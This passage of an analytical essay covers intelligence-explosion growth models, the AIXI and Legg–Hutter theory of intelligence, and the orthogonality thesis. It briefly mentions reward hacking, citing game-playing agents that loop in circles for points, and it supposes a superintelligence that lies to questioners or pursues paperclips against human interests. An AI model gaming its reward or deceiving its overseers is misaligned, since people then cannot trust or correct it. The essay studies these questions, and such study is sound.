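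One of those two numbers looks too favourable, because a doubled workforce would normally duplicate some work and achieve less than twice as much. If doubling the workforce exactly doubled the pace, and r stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast.

The calculation also leaves out something that points the other way, because it starts at today's pace and ignores the huge workforce that full automation would add at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. This implies about 20 million automated researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more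 computing power to run than today's systems.

### Computing power, difficult tasks and slow processes

The 17-month estimate accounts for diminishing returns but no other frictions. Chan and colleagues consider others, but there is less evidence for most of them.

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs for its products. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms alone would not solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for large training runs in the same proportion. If researchers can reliably predict from small experiments what will work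 at a large scale, computing power would limit progress much less. They already make some such predictions, but nobody knows how far they can extend the method.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a gain of about 6,930 times in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They traced a factor of about 2,700 to changes that help more at larger scales, which leaves only a 2.6-fold gain that does not depend on scale. On that evidence, software would have improved far less if computing power had stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for algorithms that work well on bigger computers because they expected to have bigger computers. If computing power had stayed fixed, they might have found other improvements. We cannot tell from the historical record alone which explanation is right.

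Training data could also run short. After 2028, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own successful attempts at problems. That works less well in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and costly experiment.

The evidence on tasks that are hard to automate is mostly theoretical. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, an explosion could happen despite such tasks if automation of both software and hardware research advanced quickly enough. But Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow the rest.

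There is no direct evidence on slow processes either. The most important is training, which can take three months or more. Developers could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. In Burtsev's model, if his number is 1.5 and a full development cycle takes three months, a small gain can grow by at most half every three months, or about fivefold in a year, however much staff or computing power the developer adds.

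### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to its own research for progress to keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of computing power stay fixed. They study a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They measure the strength of each step and multiply the three numbers together. If the result is above 1, each improvement in algorithms leads to a larger one on the next pass through the loop.

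They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

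The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which, even if accurate, would come to 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. The gain per point could also be higher for the newest models than the average since early 2025.

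The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which a gain of 9 per cent would exceed. If AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain is about 4 per cent per point, which is below the threshold under either assumption. Staff estimates of how much faster AI makes them are weak evidence for choosing between these cases, so the answer is more likely "not yet" than "yes", but this is far from certain.

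Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some of AI's abilities, which would fall short of superintelligence. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, which are relatively easy to test, but that might not make AI much better at work where success is hard to measure. The loop could also stall after a short spurt. For instance, if a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as efficient.

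### More tasks or more workers

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects that most growth models assume enough weak researchers can replace an excellent one. In those models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

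In his model, an explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50 per cent success. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After allowing for the progress that came from more computing power, he gets returns of 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires.

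For efficiency, he estimates returns of only 1.07, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. His four sources for efficiency disagree widely. Using only the lowest would put the returns at about 0.1, and using only the highest would put them at about 1.4.

Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times, drawing each input from its plausible range. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the runs. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the runs, and knowing its true rate of growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

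How far r is above 1 matters as much as whether it is above 1 at all, because returns only just above 1 would also make for a very slow explosion. Suppose r is exactly 1.07, the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, and doubling the workforce doubles the pace. The tenfold speedup would then take more than seven years and about 51 doublings of software quality. Software would have to become some two quadrillion times better, and it would almost certainly reach some limit first.

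The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. In the model, people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe what would happen if AI took over research completely.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds.

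Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The interviews suggest reasons to be wary of both groups. Company researchers see unreleased systems and have watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, but their employers depend on investors. Academics face less commercial pressure, but one said that raising such ideas at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

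The sample cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and some of those who agreed had already written about self-improvement or were recommended by other participants. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic reported in 2026. They are more useful for showing what obstacles informed people expect. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out experiments and choosing good ones, and often expected the choice to be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit, more than twice as many as mentioned data.

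### The missing experiment

Whether computing power is the bottleneck depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of it. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from past changes in the prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a laboratory randomly varies how much research labour and computing power its teams get, then compares their progress. If a team with twice the labour got almost as far as one with twice the labour and twice the computing power, computing power would not be limiting research much. If the extra labour made hardly any difference, millions of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

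The experiment would be expensive, though a laboratory could reduce the cost by using AI agents as the extra labour. A cheaper but weaker substitute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The laboratory would also need to repeat the full experiment with models of several sizes, to find out whether the computing power needed for useful experiments grows as fast as the largest models do.

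## Is there one scale of intelligence and one best possible mind?

The claim that there is one best possible mind requires a measure of intelligence, which the growth models can do without. The most complete attempt at one is by the computer scientists Marcus Hutter, who devised the ideal agent AIXI, and Shane Legg.

### A score for every possible agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence, most of which describe someone succeeding at something in surroundings they don't fully know. They condensed these into one definition, on which an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach goals across many different environments. They then expressed each part of the definition mathematically.

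In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the player keeps them if they correctly guess the number of heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. Almost any game, problem or job can take the same form.

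The Legg–Hutter score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

- π (pi) is the agent's policy, the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- ν (nu) is one environment, including the rule by which it gives out reward.
- V(π, ν) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- w(ν) is the weight of that environment, or how much it counts.
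- Σ means adding up the results for every computable environment, which is every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's score.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give each one a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

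They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next number is 58. Both answers fit the data, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

The score ranks some familiar machines sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can do nothing useful in any other environment. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but engineers would have to reprogram Deep Blue. A crude program that tracks which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would do, because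 much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, which is a small part of what a computer could simulate.

### Why AIXI comes top

The weighted sum of a policy's rewards equals the reward it can expect in an environment drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities. The top score therefore goes to the policy with the highest expected reward under those probabilities. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, but it can learn from what it sees.

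In the coin game, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that both coins are fair and a 10 per cent chance that both have two heads. In the first round, guessing one head wins 45 per cent of the time and guessing two wins 32.5 per cent, so the best guess is one. Both coins then land heads. Two-headed coins always do this and fair coins do it a quarter of the time, so the probability that the coins are two-headed rises to about 31 per cent. Guessing two now wins about 48 per cent of the time and guessing one about 35 per cent, so a good player switches to two.

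AIXI does this with every computable environment at once. It starts with the weights as its probabilities, updates them after each observation, considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No policy can get a higher score, because the score is that same expected total reward. This is not surprising, since Legg and Hutter derived the score from the equations for AIXI.

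AIXI also doesn't win everywhere. The best possible mind, on this definition, is the one with the best average performance. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" For the first twelve rounds, anyone who says yes gets the note. An intelligent player will then say yes again, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

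### AIXI as the end of a continuum

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the score to describe where AI progress might lead. Its continuum runs from a system about as capable as a median human, through superintelligence, to AIXI. To count as superintelligent, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

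AIXI is incomputable, since no program can find the shortest description of every environment, so real systems can only approach it from below. Some known algorithms are guaranteed to get closer with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. AIXI also considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains AIXI isn't computable, so it can't reason about itself as part of the world or about a second AIXI. Researchers have recently extended the theory to deal with this.

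Genewein and colleagues also expect abilities to be uneven. Even if the score rises smoothly with computing power, a real system may be far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. A specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is certain to overtake it only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks. They write that their use of the score "is not literal", and offer the score as a formal basis for the idea of ever broader ability.

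The report discusses one possible problem in only a few sentences. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice. The choice also matters in theory because it sets the weights.

### Different weights, different winners

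Suppose there are only two environments. In the Orchard most unfamiliar fruit is good to eat, and in the Swamp most of it is poisonous. One policy tries new fruit and the other eats only what it knows.

| Policy | Reward in the Orchard | Reward in the Swamp | Score if the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 | Score if the weights are 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try new fruit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
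| Eat known fruit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The adventurous eater is more intelligent than the cautious one under the first set of weights and less intelligent under the second, though neither policy has changed. We can't say which is more intelligent without first deciding how much each environment counts.

Legg and Hutter hoped that the choice of reference machine would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Any reference machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes every program length by a limited amount. This is enough for an agent that only makes predictions, because a poor choice of machine leads to a limited number of extra mistakes before the data outweigh its effect.

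Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such protection. Their main construction is a "dogmatic prior", a prior being the set of probabilities that an agent starts with. It works as follows:

1. Pick any policy that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing".
2. Describe an environment that behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect for as long as the agent follows this policy. After the first departure, the reward is 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
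3. Choose a reference machine on which that environment has a very short program, so that it gets about 99 per cent of the weight. All the other environments share the rest.

AIXI now does nothing. If it departs from the policy, it is 99 per cent sure of getting no further reward, so it can expect at most about 0.01. If it expects more than that from doing nothing, say 0.2, doing nothing is its best action. Experience won't change its belief in the threat, because the threatening environment looks exactly like the ordinary ones while AIXI obeys. It can test the threat only by disobeying, and it won't risk that unless its expected reward under the policy falls close to zero.

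In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns reward by predicting a string of ones and zeros. The chosen policy gets only every third digit right, and so does AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior, while random guessing would get half right.

AIXI can come as close as you like to the lowest possible score if it starts with a dogmatic prior and is scored with ordinary weights. An unmodified AIXI can also score badly if the weights are chosen to defeat it, with nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other leads to the maximum reward. And for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there are weights that bring it as close as you like to the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

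A defender can reply that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. The reply has some merit, since the theorems show that bad machines exist, not that an ordinary one would behave badly. But nobody has found a good test for naturalness. The most serious attempt was to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but no stable ranking of this kind exists. Another option is to require that a machine be easy to translate to and from a standard one, but we would still have to choose the standard. This requirement may not exclude the bad machines either, since by Leike and Hutter's figures, the machine behind the 99 per cent prior needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

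More exploration doesn't restore a clear best agent either. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp eventually does about as well on average as its situation allows, whichever reference machine it starts from. To do this, it has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, since an agent that can no longer get any reward is doing as well as its situation allows.

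### Is any policy worse whatever the weights?

Perhaps the weights are needed only when each eater does better in a different environment. A third eater who earned 0.95 in the Orchard and 0.65 in the Swamp would beat both of the others under any weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a result that seems not to depend on the reference machine.

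Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the set of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality can't show that one policy is better than another. For any policy and any supposedly superior rival, there is a situation in which they first act differently. A simple environment leads up to that situation, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent makes the original policy's choice and no reward forever if it makes any other. The rival does worse there, so it isn't at least as good in every environment. The same argument shows that even AIXI isn't at least as good in every environment as a policy of doing nothing.

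### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of superintelligence often cite a better-known result with a similar moral, David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem about search methods. The smallest example has two inputs, A and B, each with an output of 0 or 1, so there are four possible functions. A searcher wants to find a 1 and can test either input first.

| Function | Output for A | Output for B | Found by testing A first | Found by testing B first |
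|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method finds a 1 on the first test in two cases out of four. After two tests both have tested every input, so neither method is better. A cleverer method couldn't do better either, because testing A gives no information about B. Of the two functions with a 0 at A, one has a 0 at B and the other has a 1. For any finite number of inputs and outputs, every search method that never repeats a test does equally well when averaged over all the functions.

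The theorem depends on a very strong assumption, so it doesn't by itself show, as some critics conclude, that any mind which gains in one area must lose in another. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when every function in a set is equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that swapping the outputs among the inputs always produces another function in the set. A set containing only functions 3 and 4 fails this test, because swapping the outputs of function 3 gives function 2. In a world with only those two functions, testing A first succeeds every time and testing B first succeeds half the time.

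Sets of functions that are closed under permutation quickly become rare as the number of inputs grows. With two possible outputs, 7 of the 15 possible sets are closed when there are two inputs, 15 of 255 when there are three, and 31 of 65,535 when there are four. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

If the world were a uniform draw from all possible functions, you couldn't use yesterday's events to predict today's, and humans would be no better than lizards at solving problems. Humans are better than lizards at an enormous range of problems, so the world isn't a uniform draw. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think machines can't be better than humans over a similarly wide range.

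This reply supports the possibility of general learning, but it doesn't establish a single scale of intelligence. To rank all minds, we would need to know how likely or how important each kind of problem is, and the theorem's failure shows only that the problems don't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, as they do, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for their weights. Someone could instead give more weight to tasks that people care about, as Genewein and colleagues suggest for readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad. The best mind would then be best by a human standard, and a different mind could be best by another standard.

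### Kelly's objection and the evidence from tests

The writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but we don't call squirrels superhuman. Kelly also thinks that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He expects AI to produce a growing variety of minds, each better than us in some ways but none better at everything.

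The usual reply is that abilities can be distinct and still be correlated. Sprinting and high jumping are different skills, but people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, so it makes sense to call someone fit. Mental abilities might be correlated in AI systems because the same learning method works on many problems, or because developers work on whatever is weakest, as a car maker with a fixed budget would fix a bad gearbox before improving an excellent engine.

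If Kelly is right about trade-offs, a model that improves at mathematics should tend to stay the same or get worse at something else, and specialized systems should keep outperforming general ones. If abilities instead go together, a model's score on one test should predict its scores on others, including tests of skills its developers weren't targeting.

So far the test scores support the second prediction. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed AI models' test scores with the statistics that psychologists use on human intelligence tests. All 28 correlations between eight tests were positive, with an average of 0.82. On five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the differences among 19 models. In humans the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent. Part of this pattern arises because newer models are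 better at everything. After Krakauer allowed for release dates, the correlations between the five tests were all still positive and one factor explained 77 per cent of the differences.

Larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and ten tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which one factor explained about 66 per cent, but also another in which the correlations were weaker and the results divided into separate factors, including language modelling and reasoning.

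Krakauer thinks the general factor is now breaking up, and reports that it explained only 64 per cent of the variation among models released after September 2024. He acknowledges that this figure comes from just four models, too few to confirm a change. He also found that seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative once he subtracted the general factor. The subtraction itself produces most of this apparent evidence for Kelly's trade-off. When five tests contribute about equally to a general factor, what remains after subtracting it must add up to roughly zero for each model, so a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. If the five remainders vary about equally, their average correlation will be about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

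A better reason for caution is that the tests may correlate so well because they largely measure the same thing, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* warns. Developers also train their models on overlapping data and aim for high scores on the same well-known tests. Strong correlations among scores on written questions with checkable answers are weak evidence about abilities that nobody tests.

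AI abilities can also be correlated and still compare very unevenly with human abilities. Suppose people score 50 on each of two tests, an older model scores 20 and 60, and a newer one scores 40 and 90. Both scores rise together, but the newer model is still below humans on the first test. This is roughly what Genewein and colleagues mean by uneven progress.

Kelly is right that there may be no order for many pairs of minds, but "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning without one. A system that did better than the best people at every cognitive task they perform would be superhuman however many dimensions there are, just as the third eater beat the other two whatever the weights. His argument from trade-offs doesn't rule this out. Trade-offs are unavoidable for a mind that is already as good as its resources allow, and there is little reason to think that the human brain is such a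 mind. A computer system could also use more resources than a brain, or contain many specialists and pass each problem to the right one. (Whether such a collective would count as one agent is a separate question.)

The lack of a single dimension is a bigger problem for simple arguments for an intelligence explosion. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in different senses. He means the whole range of human cognitive abilities when he argues that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI, but a single quantity when he puts intelligence into a growth equation. If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, the equation has no one variable to describe, while if it is a single quantity like IQ, a machine could have a great deal of it and still be bad at designing AI.

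The criticism is fair when applied to Bostrom's equation, but it largely doesn't apply to the later models, which don't measure intelligence. A system could also improve several abilities at once even if those abilities don't form a single quantity.

### Where AIXI gets its goal

Even if someone solved the problem of the weights and proved that AIXI, with those weights, was the best possible mind, we wouldn't know what that mind would do, because AIXI gets its goal from outside. Legg and Hutter decided against building a fixed goal into each agent, since each agent could then have only one goal. They also decided against explaining the goal in words, because every agent would then have to understand language. Instead, their agent receives rewards through a channel, and the environment determines what earns them.

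Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal. A dog may want only treats, but its owner can use treats to teach it to fetch a ball or guard a house. If a hospital rewarded one AIXI for each patient who recovered, and a factory rewarded an identical one for each paperclip, the two would start with the same algorithm and weights but end up doing entirely different things.

The goals can even be exact opposites. Leike and Hutter point out that replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns AIXI, which seeks the most reward, into an agent that seeks the least. They call this agent AIXI's twin sister, and it needs as much skill to find the worst possible outcome as AIXI needs to find the best. Müller and Cannon would expect a fully intelligent agent to reflect on its final goals, but AIXI's equations include no step for evaluating whether the reward is worth having.

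## Would all very intelligent agents come to want the same thing?

Unlike AIXI, other minds might reconsider their goals as they learned more. Those that reasoned well enough might all arrive at the same goals, an idea called the convergence thesis. The rival orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

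Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, so that each point pairs a level of intelligence with a goal. He thinks that, with a few exceptions, an agent could exist at any point. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

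Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not require sensible goals. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Bostrom doesn't dispute Parfit's view that the preference is irrational, but the man could still plan his life brilliantly around it, for example by booking every painful operation for a Tuesday.

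Bostrom allows three exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals. A goal may also need a certain amount of processing power before it can guide an agent's decisions. And a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, says the thesis is false if taken literally. He adds that a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

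### Hume and the oracle

One support for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. New facts can still change what someone tries to do. In a comment on *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay published by Oxford University Press, a reader gives the example of someone who wants gin and puts down their glass on learning that it contains petrol. That person still wants gin. If Hume is right, a superintelligence could know every fact and still want to count grains of sand.

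Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom argues that the thesis does not depend on it. He only sketches three alternatives, but any one of them would be enough. Some beliefs might motivate an agent, but a strong enough desire could override them. An agent might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or engineers might be able to build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

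Armstrong's support is more practical. He describes how to assemble an intelligent agent with whatever goal you like:

1. Build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions.
2. Build a second system, about as capable as a person, and give it goal G.
3. Have the second system ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then take the action that best achieves G.

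Suppose the oracle predicts that a dam will power ten thousand homes and wipe out the salmon in a river. Given this same prediction, a system whose goal is to produce electricity builds the dam, and one whose goal is to protect salmon doesn't. An oracle combined with a system that uses its predictions to pursue goal G makes a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that nobody could build such an oracle. They also have to say that a human society determined to build an efficient machine with goal G would fail even with a million years and vast resources.

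A believer in convergence could accept the part about oracles and say that any system able to answer such broad questions would already have goals of its own, and might lie to a questioner with bad intentions. This reply is coherent, but every planner has to predict what its actions will lead to, and it is hard to see why it would lose that skill when someone else picks the action.

The construction only works if the second system can recognise which predicted outcome serves G. That is easy if G is a number of paperclips and much harder if G is a good life for everyone, so Armstrong's argument works best for goals that are easy to measure.

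### Possible minds and likely minds

Showing that a mind could exist does not show how likely anyone is to build it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance that real AI systems will be unfriendly. The strongest is that intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, which would make a friendly superintelligence extremely unlikely. The post argues that Bostrom and Armstrong support only the weakest claim.

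The boldest claim often rests on counting possible goals. Very few of the enormous number of possible goals leave room for people, so a goal drawn at random would almost certainly be a bad one. But developers don't draw goals at random. Most arrangements of letters are gibberish, yet authors produce sentences because they are trying to. The count therefore matters only to the extent that developers miss the goal they aim for.

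How often they would miss is an empirical question. The post lists several reasons why intelligence and human-friendly goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want their systems to be safe for people. The easiest way to build a general intelligence might be to copy an evolved brain, which would bring evolved motives with it. A system might also have to acquire some real sense of social responsibility to model social behaviour well. Bostrom, however, thinks that simple goals such as making paperclips would be easier to build into an AI than human values, which would make human-friendly goals less likely.

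There is some evidence from existing systems that great skill can go with a pointless goal. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung, a philosopher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, notes that engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to do well on more or less any reward function, provided that rewards aren't too rare. Systems trained on video games often find ways to score points without playing as the designers intended, and one kept moving in circles indefinitely because that earned rewards.

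Dung cautions that this may not extend to more general systems. A game-playing system needs only a narrow set of skills, and nobody knows whether engineers could use any reward they chose to train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards produce such broad ability, a superintelligence could have only a limited range of goals. It is also less clear what counts as the final goal of a system trained in some other way.

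### The case for convergence

Most people who expect convergence rely on one of three ideas. The most direct is that there are moral truths and that knowing them changes what you want. It needs three positions in philosophy to hold together:

- **moral realism:** some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them
- **moral knowledge:** a sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which claims those are
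- **moral internalism:** anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

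Even philosophers who hold all three positions don't have to expect convergence. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Others say stronger motives can outweigh the moral one.

Dung's main objection applies even to the strict version, in which moral judgement always motivates. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give wise advice but feel no pull to act on any of it. A strict internalist accepts that such a person could exist, but says that when the professor says "I ought to keep my promise", they don't express a genuine moral judgement. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. On this theory, it would merely have failed to make a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

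This objection seems right to me about internalism. But internalism is a theory of what counts as a moral judgement, so we can't use it to predict whether a clever machine will make any.

According to the Kantian argument in the Oxford University Press essay, some things are worth wanting and others are not, so better knowledge should change an agent's desires until all rational agents agree. In the essay's example, every rational agent wants knowledge because it helps with almost any goal, and superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and give up their old aims to serve it. Nobody can rule this out, but there is no evidence for it, and it doesn't answer Hume's question of why learning about a purpose would make an agent adopt it.

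The reader who raised the example of the gin also thinks the essay gets Kant wrong. Kant's moral law is a formal principle that restricts how any agent may act, and it does not direct everyone towards the same end. If so, two perfect Kantians could both keep their promises while one spent its life building cathedrals and the other studied beetles. Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents, which is also a limit on conduct. Even if these arguments succeed, they lead to shared rules and leave agents free to have different final goals.

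### Does intelligence include ethics?

Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, argues that people who separate intelligence from ethics have defined intelligence too narrowly, and that the paperclip maximiser is a contradiction. He reasons that to control a complex world, a system needs an accurate model of it, including itself and everything it depends on. Such a system would see that destroying its surroundings would undermine its own plans. Morari adds that any large goal has to break down into smaller ones that conflict, as when a firm's product department wants higher quality and its operations department wants lower costs. He regards whatever settles those conflicts as equivalent to ethics.

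The argument shows only that a capable planner would be prudent, and Morari wants a stronger conclusion. A farmer who understands ecology looks after the soil and the bees because the crop depends on them, but poisons the slugs. Knowing more ecology makes the farmer better at both. Settling conflicts between smaller goals doesn't require ethics either. A paperclip company can settle every dispute between its departments by choosing whichever option yields more paperclips.

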